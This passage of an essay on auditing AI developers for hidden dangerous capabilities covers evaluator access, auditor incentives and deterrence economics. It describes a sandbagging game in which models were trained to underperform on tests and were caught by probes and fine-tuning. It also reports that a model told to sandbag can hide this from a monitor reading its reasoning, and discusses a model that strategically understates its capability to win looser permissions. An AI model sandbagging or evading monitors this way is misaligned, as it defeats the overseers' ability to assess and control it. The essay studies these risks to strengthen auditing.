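Methods that used only a model's inputs and outputs did worst. The red team had given the honest models harmless quirks, such as switching languages, which looked like signs of sandbagging to people reading transcripts. Probes did better. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for patterns associated with deception in the numbers inside a model as it works. The blue team's probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers on many tasks, but the quirks also set them off, and the team had no good way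 to tell when to trust the results.

In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the test in question restored every sandbagger's full performance, and the team found the sandbagger it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, presumably because a worked example can teach a model something new as well as bring out what it already knows. The team finished with only two of five classifications correct.

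Only some kinds of training exposed the sandbaggers. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not, and neither did training them on examples from tests where they had been performing honestly.

The false positives matter fairly little when an audit is used to decide what safeguards a model needs, because a model that can do something dangerous after one example is worth guarding against whether it was hiding the ability or just learned it. But they make an audit nearly useless for punishing concealment, since a developer that expects to be accused whether or not it hides anything has no reason to be honest. An auditor who is allowed to train the model may therefore be likely to find the capability and still be unable to prove that anyone hid it.

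This method is also harder to use at the frontier because auditors need correct answers to train the model on. The blue team got its examples from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, but auditors of the strongest model in the world can't do that. They would have to find experts who can write a correct solution to a weapons problem, and for the most severe tests there may be no such expert.

Taylor and colleagues are careful not to overgeneralize from their results. The game had ten models, counting the practice round, and one blue team, which is too few to calculate a value of *d*. Both sandbaggers in the real game derived from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B, and all the tests had clear right answers. The game resembles the case of a dishonest developer quite closely, because people trying to fool the auditors could train the models. A model that sandbags on its own initiative might be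 easier to catch, because it might reason about its plan in writing, but it might also resist the retraining that worked here.

The hope that written reasoning would reveal sandbagging has weakened since then. The researchers thought that models of the time probably couldn't get past even basic monitoring. OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, suggests that a model told to sandbag can now usually hide it from a monitor that reads its reasoning. The test is evidence of ability rather than inclination, but ability is what matters when a developer wants to conceal a capability, because the developer can tell the model to sandbag.

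### What more access can find

The blue team did better once it could train the models, which most outside evaluators aren't allowed to do. Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the strict definition of auditing given earlier, created four AI Assurance Levels to show such differences. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems in which auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. AAL-2 and AAL-3 give auditors progressively more access and rely less on the company's word. AAL-4 is continuous verification, designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors. A clean result at AAL-1 mainly protects against error and exaggeration. If a developer were determined to cheat, a clean result would mean little unless it came from near the top of the scale.

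Existing audits are far from certain to find a hidden capability. The people who reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025 saw far more than ordinary testers do, yet they acknowledged that a developer determined to game the review could have done it.

In September 2026, METR (2026) published a short evaluation of whether Claude Opus 5.5 was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic. For its capability tests, METR used five tasks and had ten business days of access to the model through an API, the interface ordinary software customers use to send requests to a model. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR said it was not trying to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

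At about the same time, METR studied the same broad question with much better access. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's published figure, in the Haiku 5.5 system card, was 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

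The gap between 1.7 and 2 is well within METR's margin of error, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding anything. But an evaluator with access only to released models could not have included the unreleased ones, however skilled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) has a more consequential finding. The reviewers, who had read a private version of the risk report and a great deal of other internal data, agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

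Auditors need time as well as permission. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, but they spent six days there over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They pointed out gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report from an incomplete record.

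Giving an evaluator an employee's access would help more against some of the kinds of concealment described at the start than against others. If staff have found a dangerous capability and left it out of the published report, an evaluator who can read the internal results has a good chance of noticing. If the company has supplied a weakened version of the model, the evaluator can compare it with the one that employees use. A decision never to run a damaging test is harder to catch because it produces no result to find. Any evidence will be in emails and people's memories, so interviews and access to messages matter more here than access to the model.

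### What came of the September pledges

When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the embedding pledge in September 2026, he said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify how.

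In the negotiations that followed, the companies offered less than they had promised. Reuters reported, from two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak to competitors. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Because so few organizations are qualified, the second rule would exclude a good deal of expertise. By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

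METR got its employee-like access a week later. Anthropic is also creating a tier between METR's and SecureBio's more restrictive one. Evaluators in that tier will see more than SecureBio does and can publish on much the same terms as METR, according to a Reuters report on NDTV's site. The company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR, which had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. These exercises tested safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities, but they suggest that outsiders with a few weeks of internal access can find problems that the company's own staff have missed.

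Access also depends on whether employees feel able to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But if employees believe him, interviews will reveal less, and so will the informal tips that outside detection partly depends on.

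METR's study of Anthropic is the best example so far of what deep access produces. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* that the study began well before the embedding pledge and is separate from it. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, a respectable one in this case, was that the information could help other developers go faster. The auditors' chance of finding something has therefore increased much more than other people's ability to check their reasoning.

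Better access may help most when evaluators use it repeatedly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies rather than single models, using both public models and models the companies shared. METR designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals rather than at product launches, so evaluators have some chance of finding a capability in a model that a developer uses internally and never releases.

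### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor can find a capability and still not report it, or report it so mildly that nobody acts. For the developer, either outcome has the same effect as a test that missed the capability. So *d* depends on the auditor's incentives as well as its methods.

In their report on the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings but said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They said this worry had influenced their judgement about what to write and what to redact. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. That knowledge can affect evaluators even if nobody threatens them.

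METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses. It is funded by donations, and in August it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. NDTV reports that it does accept free model access and free usage from developers, which it also uses for its own research. By contrast, Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they examine.

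Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. This money could pay for many of the expensive severe tests that Bova and colleagues' model calls for, but it could also make an evaluator very reluctant to lose the client. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

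Paying auditors mainly for catching unsafe behaviour can discourage them from improving their methods. *Both Eyes Open* (2024), another paper by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, shows how this can happen when a government wants good audits but can't tell good auditors from bad ones. In its model, companies and auditors gradually adopt whichever strategies earn them the most. Companies respond to good auditors by behaving well, which leaves those auditors with nothing to catch. Better methods then no longer earn the auditors anything, so they stop investing in them. The researchers recommend paying auditors every time unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have found.

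That rule sounds right to me for AI, but it needs someone who can discover what auditors miss. If a hidden capability is never discovered, the careless auditor collects the same fee as the careful one. A government that adopted the rule would need a second source of information about the same models.

Researchers tested roughly this combination on real firms in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to hire outside environmental auditors. The plants chose and paid the auditors, much as Anthropic chose and pays Accenture. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial, run with the state regulator, that covered 473 plants. About half kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a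 fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians remeasured pollution at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59%. Even if all those reports were correct, they exposed only about one offender in eight. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

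The auditors in Gujarat already had access to the chimneys and the instruments to measure their emissions. Changing who chose them, paid them and checked their work was enough to make their reports very different. Because the researchers made these changes together, the trial can't show how much the payment alone mattered. I suspect the repeat measurements caused much of the difference, since a fixed fee from a neutral source removes the reason to lie but gives auditors no reason to be careful.

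The lesson is harder to apply to AI, partly because competent teams can get very different results from the same model, as GPT-4 Turbo's hacking scores show. Competent technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, so a false pollution reading in Gujarat was stronger evidence against an auditor than a low result would be in AI. Gujarat also has hundreds of plants and many auditing firms, while AI has only a handful of advanced developers and hardly more organizations able to examine them, so there would be few auditors to assign at random.

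The repeat check should still be feasible. A second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model, with the same access as the first team and the right to train the model. A public fund could pay both teams. None of the arrangements announced by November 2026 includes such a check, and Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who examines them.

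## When hiding a capability pays the developer

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) gave economists their usual method for working out whether a given chance of being caught will deter someone. In his model, a person commits an offence if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker included tax evasion and other white-collar crime among offences, so the model extends easily to a company that misleads an auditor.

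### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a developer's staff find, a few weeks before launch, that their new AI model has passed a capability threshold. If the company admits this, it has to delay the launch by six weeks to build safeguards. At a profit of $50 million a week, keeping quiet is worth $300 million. This gain from hiding, *G*, is smaller than the value of the product because an honest developer can still sell it later.

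If someone exposes the developer, it forfeits that gain and suffers a further loss, the sanction *S*. With a detection probability of *p*, the expected payoff from hiding is

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pS*

Disclosure pays zero on this scale, so hiding pays if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pS*. Rearranging gives *G* > *p*(*G* + *S*), which means that hiding pays whenever *p* is below

*p*\* = *G*/(*G* + *S*)

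This is the deterrence threshold. If the sanction is $900 million (an invented figure, like the gain), *p*\* is 300/1,200, or 25%. With the first worked example's detection probability of 0.37, hiding would cost this developer $144 million on average. If the auditors leave the capability off their list, *p* falls to 0.1 and hiding would earn the developer $180 million on average.

In Becker's own formula, an offender pays the penalty but keeps the proceeds, so the threshold is *G*/*S*, or 33% in the base case. An AI developer would probably keep some but not all of its gain after exposure. A company that launched six weeks early and went undetected for a year already has the revenue, and some of the customers it won will stay. If it keeps a share *k* of the gain, the threshold is *G*/((1 − *k*)*G* + *S*), or 29% when *k* is one half. Late detection therefore deters less than early detection,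 even if the sanction is the same.

| Gain from hiding | Sanction | *p*\* if the developer forfeits the gain | *p*\* if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $900 million | 25% | 33% |
| $300 million | $600 million | 33% | 50% |
| $300 million | $1 million | 99.7% | No chance of detection is enough |
| $5 billion | $600 million | 89% | No chance of detection is enough |

In the two rows without a figure, the gain is larger than the sanction, so a developer that keeps the gain would profit even if exposure were certain.

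### What the law can take away

American state law doesn't allow fines anywhere near $900 million. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, caps penalties at $1 million per violation (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2025). A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act lists much the same failures, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*).

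If the developer in the base case risked only a $1 million fine, the audit would need a 99.7% chance of catching it to deter it. Each violation counts separately, so fines can add up, but twenty maximum fines would only lower the threshold to 94%. It would take 900 of them to equal the sanction in the base case.

California cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. These cuts matter little for deterrence in this example, because a $10 million fine gives a threshold of 97% and a $30 million fine gives 91%, and no existing audit comes close to either. Both laws define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine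 is less than a day's sales for even the smallest company they cover.

Under Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The grounds include supplying misleading information and refusing access for an evaluation. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million, which gives a threshold of 33% in the base case. The example audit, at 37%, would just about deter it.

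Turnover is a poor guide to what a developer gains by hiding a capability, though. Suppose disclosing it would keep the company's best product off the general market for most of a year, at a cost of $5 billion. With the same $600 million fine, the threshold is 89%. If outside detection is 0.1, auditors could reach that threshold only if they were certain to test for the capability and had an 88% chance of finding it. These figures assume that the Commission imposes the maximum fine.

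Most of the deterrence therefore has to come from other losses. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm's note on SB 53, mentions lost public goodwill. A developer might also have to withdraw its AI model, fight lawsuits, and lose contracts with banks or governments. The $900 million in the base case could consist of $500 million in sales lost during a withdrawal, $250 million in cancelled contracts, $149 million in legal costs and a $1 million fine, which is about a thousandth of the total. The amounts other than the fine are guesses and could easily be too high, because customers who like a product may not care much that its maker understated what it can do.

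The threat of losing customers deters a developer from hiding a capability only if customers would find out. SB 53 exempts incident reports and employees' reports from California's public records law, according to the law firm Sidley's copy of the act. There are decent reasons for this, such as protecting the people who report. But if the state learns of a hidden capability privately and settles quietly for $1 million, the developer keeps its contracts and pays only the settlement.

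A forced withdrawal can also hurt people besides the developer. Becker points out that this is true of most punishments other than fines, which cost society almost nothing because the money only changes hands. If hospitals and software firms depend on an AI model, a regulator may hesitate to order its withdrawal, and a developer that expects this will be less deterred by the threat.

### Exposure without a test

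For an untested capability, *p* is simply outside detection, *q*, which would have to reach 25% to deter the developer in the base case.

That may be achievable, because *q* combines several routes to discovery. Suppose employees, incidents and outside researchers each independently have a 10% chance of revealing the capability. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which is just enough.

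The chance that an employee exposes concealment rises with the number who know about it. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure is 18% with ten people and 64% with fifty. Retraining an AI model to fail an auditor's test might involve a fair number of engineers. Deciding not to pay for a laboratory trial involves only a few managers, none of whom needs to know anything incriminating. Whistleblowers are therefore least likely to expose a developer that deliberately avoids looking for a capability, and auditors also find this form of concealment the hardest to catch.

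California has tried to make reporting safer. A whistleblower gets monthly updates on the resulting investigation, and developers must tell staff who work on critical-incident risk about their rights every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Whistleblowers can also sue, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that a court can award only injunctions and attorneys' fees. An injunction might get an engineer their job back, but it won't compensate them for lost shares or for years in which nobody else in the industry would hire them. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections, according to the California Legislature analysis, so an outside specialist whom a developer hires to test for weapons knowledge may have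 less protection than an employee.

Incident reports help only after a model has displayed a capability. Even then, a near miss might not count. The same analysis lists a change that limited certain categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. If a model broke into a system but did no damage, the break-in could reveal a lot about its abilities without triggering a report under those categories.

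Outside researchers can find capabilities in products they have access to, but they can't test a model that a company keeps for internal work. They may also lack the money to find out everything a model can do. California's planned public computing cluster, CalCompute, could help a little. Regulatory Oversight says it would let researchers, agencies and start-ups use advanced AI models that they couldn't develop themselves.

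### What happened when audits became certain in Indonesia

In the formula, a developer behaves better when detection is more likely. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether people do this by randomly changing the audit probability for villages building roads in East and Central Java. Each village had received money from a national programme, typically about $8,800, to surface a dirt road. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of projects. After receiving the money but before starting construction, 283 of the 608 villages in the study learned that they were certain to be audited.

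Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. His engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material the villages had used, asked local suppliers about prices, and interviewed villagers about wages. They also built test roads to find out how much material is normally lost without theft. Olken defined missing spending as the gap between what a village claimed to have spent and what its road should have cost.

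On the roads' main items, the gap was 27.7% in villages with the usual audit risk and 19.2% in villages that expected an audit, a fall of about 8 percentage points, or nearly a third. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and one of Olken's alternative calculations gave a fall of only 4.8 points. When he included smaller projects the villages had built alongside the roads, the fall was 9 points and the statistical evidence was stronger.

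The threat of an audit seems to have reduced missing spending. Auditors checked some villages both during and after construction, and others only after the road was finished and the engineers had measured it. Missing spending fell by about the same amount in both groups, so the auditors didn't reduce it by correcting problems on site.

Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages they visited, but most of the problems were procedural. In 38%, officials hadn't followed the tendering rules, and in 17% they lacked enough receipts. Such findings may embarrass an official, but they don't prove that he stole anything, and prosecutions were rare. Villages with better administrative marks from the auditors also had less money missing by the engineers' count, so the auditors could see signs of theft even though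 they couldn't prove it.

An AI auditor who trains a suspect model and sees its score jump has a similar problem, because the jump doesn't prove that the developer hid anything. For deterrence, *p* should include only discoveries that lead to consequences. Suppose the developer in the base case always loses its gain when exposed but is sanctioned only half the time. The average sanction after exposure drops from $900 million to $450 million, and the threshold rises from 25% to 40%, so the example audit would no longer deter the developer.

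The Indonesian auditors read their findings out at open village meetings, so an official could be publicly embarrassed or lose an election. In audited villages where the head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimated that missing spending fell to about 6%. He concluded that audits and punishments work better together, as the formula also predicts.

Olken's attempts to get villagers to do the monitoring are a warning about outside detection. Sending out hundreds of invitations per village raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Missing wages fell, but missing materials did not, and materials made up about three-quarters of the spending. Olken suggests that villagers had a personal reason to check their wages, whereas each could leave it to someone else to check the materials. Anonymous comment forms helped in some cases, but only when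 the schools handed them out. When the forms were distributed through the village government, the local elite could steer them to its supporters.

A hidden capability in an AI model threatens everyone a little and no employee in particular, so it is more like the missing rocks than the missing wages. The result with the schools also supports using reporting channels that the developer doesn't run.

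Olken also found that in audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have a paid job on the road project. The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who had worked on it, so officials may have been replacing theft with favours to their families. Or, facing an audit, they may have wanted workers they could trust.

### Why real developers may not follow the formula

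A developer decides whether to hide a capability based on what it believes the detection probability to be, and it may be wrong. If the true probability is 37% but the developer thinks it is 15%, it will hide the capability and quite possibly get caught, which is bad for everyone. A weak audit with a reputation for rigor may deter developers for a while, until they notice that it never finds anything.

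*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a company decides how thoroughly to remove users' data from a trained AI model on request, and an auditor decides how intensively to check. Enforcement in the model is more cost-effective when the auditor announces the intensity in advance, because the announcement commits the auditor and the company can respond to it. The result may not apply to dangerous capabilities, which may behave differently from data deletion. It also concerns announcing how intensively auditors will check, not which capabilities they will test.

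A regulator who can't raise the chance of detection might raise the penalty instead. Becker shows that if an offender is indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the probability of detection multiplied by the fine, so doubling either has the same effect. Catching people costs money and raising a fine doesn't, so the cheapest policy would be a tiny chance of an enormous fine. He suggests that this helps explain why Anglo-Saxon countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts harshly but caught few offenders.

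Raising fines to make up for a low chance of exposure works poorly for AI developers. The law caps the fines, and no sanction can take more money than a company has. A start-up with $200 million in assets can't lose $900 million, so the chance of exposure needed to deter it in the base case is 60% instead of 25%. If an exposed developer also forfeits its gain, doubling the chance of exposure deters more than doubling the sanction. With a 10% chance of exposure and a sanction of $900 million, hiding earns $180 million on average. Doubling the sanction cuts this to $90 million, and doubling the chance of exposure cuts it to $60 million. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in American states in which the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the punishment. Those are street crimes such as burglary and robbery, and a company with lawyers may respond differently.

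The people who decide whether to hide a capability have stakes that differ from the company's. An executive might have shares that will be worth $20 million more if the product ships on time, and a job and reputation worth $5 million that she would lose in a scandal. Her threshold, the detection probability below which she gains on average by hiding the capability, is 20/25, or 80%. A scientist on her team might get a bonus of $50,000 and risk a career worth $1 million, for a threshold of about 5%. At a detection probability of 37%, the company and the scientist do better on average by being honest, but the executive does better by hiding the capability. If she makes the decision and he has to carry it out, the outcome depends largely on whether he feels able to refuse. A fine on the company would change little for her unless the board made her pay some of it.

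Some developers disclose capabilities that the formula predicts they would hide. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking, even though the announcement brought restrictions on its own product. Becker allows for such behavior with a catch-all variable that includes law-abidingness and the income available from honest work. Staff may believe in the safety policy, or the company may value its reputation with governments. Disclosure can also be good advertising, because a model that is dangerously good at hacking may appeal to security firms. For some capabilities *G* could be negative, in which case the company needs no deterrent against hiding them. Disclosure seems less likely to win customers when the capability is coaching a novice through making a nerve agent.

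### Changing the rewards instead of the penalties

Policies meant to make AI safer create much of the gain from hiding a capability, because they delay and restrict models that score high. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) analyze a mathematical version of this problem in which an AI system does the hiding and a human sets its permissions. They assume that the AI can pretend to be less capable than it is but not more capable, since nobody can fake a correct solution to a hard problem.

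In their example, the right action is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on circumstances, and the AI prefers a somewhat higher number. The difference is its bias. The human sets a cap on the AI's actions after seeing its test results. With a bias of *b*, the ideal cap is 1 − *b*, provided the AI is capable of actions that high. Suppose that more capable systems are also more biased, so that one with capability 1 has a bias of 0.3 and one with capability 0.8 has a bias of 0.22. Ideally, the human would cap the stronger system at 0.7 and the weaker one at 0.78. But then the stronger system does better by deliberately failing the hardest tests to get the looser cap.

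Bergemann and colleagues prove that the AI will report honestly only if the cap on its permissions never falls as measured capability rises, because otherwise it could get a looser cap by understating its capability. When bias increases with capability, the human can do no better than to set the same cap for every AI, which makes the test useless for setting permissions. When bias decreases with capability, the ideal caps are already looser for more capable AIs, so testing works as well as if the human had full information.

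A developer facing a capability threshold is in much the same position as the stronger system, because admitting more capability brings tighter limits. Bergemann and colleagues don't model developers, and their example has no fines or whistleblowers, so it can't show that developers hide anything. But it suggests two remedies. Regulators can back the tests with detection and sanctions, as in Becker's formula, or they can reduce what developers lose by disclosing, for instance by requiring some of the same safeguards for every advanced model, whatever its score. If these shared safeguards cut the time lost by disclosing from six weeks to two, *G* falls from $300 million to $100 million and the detection threshold falls from 25% to 10%, which is about the level that outside detection reaches on its own in the example. The drawback is that harmless models would carry safeguards they don't need.

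*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to keep dishonest companies from entering the market. In its scheme, a company pays a fee to enter and chooses a licence, which ties the price the company may charge to how its AI model performs in the regulator's tests. Suppose, for example, that the fee is $100 million and the licence is worth $400 million to a company whose model passes and nothing to one whose model fails. A company that doesn't meet the requirement but has a 20% chance of passing by luck expects $80 million from the licence, less than the fee, so it stays out. A company that meets the requirement and has a 90% chance of passing expects $360 million, so it enters. Companies that know they fall short therefore stay out without the regulator having to catch them.

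Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can separate compliant from non-compliant companies only if, roughly, any random mixture of models that fail the requirement also fails it. A single requirement may meet this condition, but several at once often won't. Suppose the regulator tolerates dangerous answers to at most 10% of hacking questions and 10% of biology questions. One model gives dangerous answers to 16% of the hacking questions and none of the biology questions, and another does the reverse, so both fail. But a company that sends each question to one of the two at random gives dangerous answers to 8% of each kind, and passes without improving either model. The regulator can tighten the rules enough to stop this, but doing so shuts out some companies that do comply.

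Concealment poses a more basic problem because the licence depends on how the model behaves in the test. A developer that has trained its model to fail the dangerous questions convincingly will get results that look like those of an honest company with a harmless product, and will be willing to pay the fee. The researchers tried their scheme on fairness and on models that rely on misleading patterns in data, where this problem is less pressing. Tests of dangerous capabilities would need good elicitation before such licences could work.

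### Whether developers have hidden capabilities

The British sandbagging contest suggests that AI developers could hide a dangerous capability from an auditor, and the cost of delay gives them a motive, but none of the evidence described so far shows a developer knowingly doing so.

Some published results made a product look good, such as OpenAI's score for o3 on the easier virology test and Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its predecessors, but both choices have innocent explanations. METR based its doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold partly on internal data that Anthropic had provided. A company trying to hide a problem would be unlikely to share such data.

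The lack of a proven case is only weak reassurance. If developers had hidden ten capabilities, each with an independent 10% chance of coming to light, the chance that the public would have heard of none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Auditors' reports in Gujarat also looked reassuring until other people measured the emissions from the chimneys.

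## How risk moves to the capabilities that are not tested

Employers can usually measure only part of what their staff do. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled what happens to the other part when pay depends on results. The employee divides effort among several tasks, and more effort on one makes effort on the others harder. If the employer rewards only the tasks it can measure, the employee shifts effort to them from the unmeasured tasks, and a bigger reward causes a bigger shift. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer can sometimes do better by paying a flat salary, even if it can measure some of the work quite well.

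An AI developer also has limited staff to spend on safeguards. If auditors test its models for biological weapons and hacking but not for manipulation, a company that wants good results has a reason to move staff away from manipulation safeguards. This is displacement, in which neglect, risk or concealment moves from what auditors test to what they don't. Attaching no consequences to any test, the equivalent of a flat salary, would stop displacement but also remove most of the point of testing.

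### An audit game with three harms

*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI audits. In its model, an AI system can cause several kinds of harm, and an audit service publishes one statistic about each, such as how often the system fails a category of safety test. The service adds random noise to the statistics to protect the people whose data it used, a technique called differential privacy. Total precision is limited, so a more precise statistic about one harm leaves less precision for the others.

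The auditor moves first and commits to a plan that the developer can see. It decides what share of its investigators' time to spend following up each statistic, and how precise each statistic should be. The harm's observability score, η, is that share of time multiplied by a measure of how informative the statistic is, and it lies between 0 and 1. The score plays roughly the same role as *cd*, the chance that an audit selects a capability and then finds it, but it isn't a probability.

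The developer then decides how much effort, *m*, to put into reducing each harm. In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, effort reduces a harm from its baseline *h* to *h* exp(−*m*) and costs *m*²/2. The developer doesn't care about the harm itself. It wants to minimise its audit exposure (the remaining harm multiplied by the observability score) plus the cost of the effort. For each harm, that sum is

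η*h* exp(−*m*) + *m*²/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives the first-order condition

η*h* exp(−*m*) = *m*

The left side is the exposure the developer avoids with a little more effort, and the right side is the cost of that effort. A more observable harm therefore gets more mitigation. If η is 0, the left side is 0 however large the harm is, and the only solution is *m* = 0. The developer then spends nothing on reducing that harm, which stays at its baseline.

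The auditor foresees this and looks for the plan with the smallest observability gap. To calculate the gap, it multiplies each remaining harm by its importance to society and by 1 − η, then adds up the results. A harm therefore adds most to the gap if it is large, important and hard to see.

The paper's worked example has three harms, each with a baseline of 1. Each harm is how much more often a screening system wrongly flags members of a particular group, and the first matters three times as much as either of the others. The arithmetic is the same for any three harms, so suppose they are biological weapons, hacking and manipulation, in that order. An even plan gives each harm a third of the investigators' time and a third of the precision. An uneven plan gives biological weapons 60% of the time and 80% of the precision, and splits the rest equally between the other two. The table adds a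 plan that isn't in the paper, in which the auditor ignores manipulation and divides the time and precision equally between biological weapons and hacking.

| Auditor's plan | Biology harm left | Hacking harm left | Manipulation harm left | Total harm, weighted by importance | Observability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 4.19 | 3.308 |
| Uneven | 0.687 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 3.97 | 2.742 |
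| Manipulation ignored | 0.748 | 0.748 | 1 | 3.99 | 2.83 |

Under the even plan, the developer puts 0.177 units of effort into each harm. Under the uneven plan, it puts 0.375 into biology and only 0.049 into each of the others. Effort rises with observability, but less than proportionally, because each extra unit of effort costs the developer more and achieves less. Biology's observability score is more than ten times hacking's, but biology gets not quite eight times the effort.

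The uneven plan leaves hacking and manipulation almost untested, but it is still better than the even plan because biology counts triple. If all three harms mattered equally, the uneven plan would be worse, with total harm rising from 2.51 to 2.59 and the observability gap from 1.98 to 2.12. Whether an auditor should accept displacement therefore depends on how much worse the harm it tests for is than the harms it neglects.

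The gap falls by 17% under the uneven plan, from 3.308 to 2.742, but weighted harm falls by only about 5%, so the fall in the gap also overstates the benefit to the public. If the developer had kept its effort the same as under the even plan, the gap would still have fallen to about 2.73, because the auditor is looking harder at the harm that counts most.

The developer in this example has money to spare, so its effort on each harm depends only on that harm's own score. Under the uneven plan, it puts less effort into hacking because the auditor gives hacking less attention, not because work on biology has taken staff away. The kind of displacement Holmström and Milgrom describe appears when the budget runs out. Suppose biology and hacking both have a score of 0.2, and the developer can afford 0.1 units of effort on each. If the auditor doubles biology's score and leaves hacking's score and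 tests unchanged, effort on biology rises to about 0.125 and effort on hacking falls by about a third, to 0.066.

Burnat and Davidson prove a related result for two equally large harms and a developer that spends its whole budget. If one harm is more observable and the other carries at least as much weight in the gap, the developer's response makes the gap larger than an equal split of effort would. Without such conditions, the response can make the gap larger or smaller. They also simulated an auditor that takes the developer's response into account. When some harms mattered more than others, the gap was 13–20% smaller with this auditor than with one that divided its attention by importance alone, but the advantage disappeared under the strictest privacy protection.

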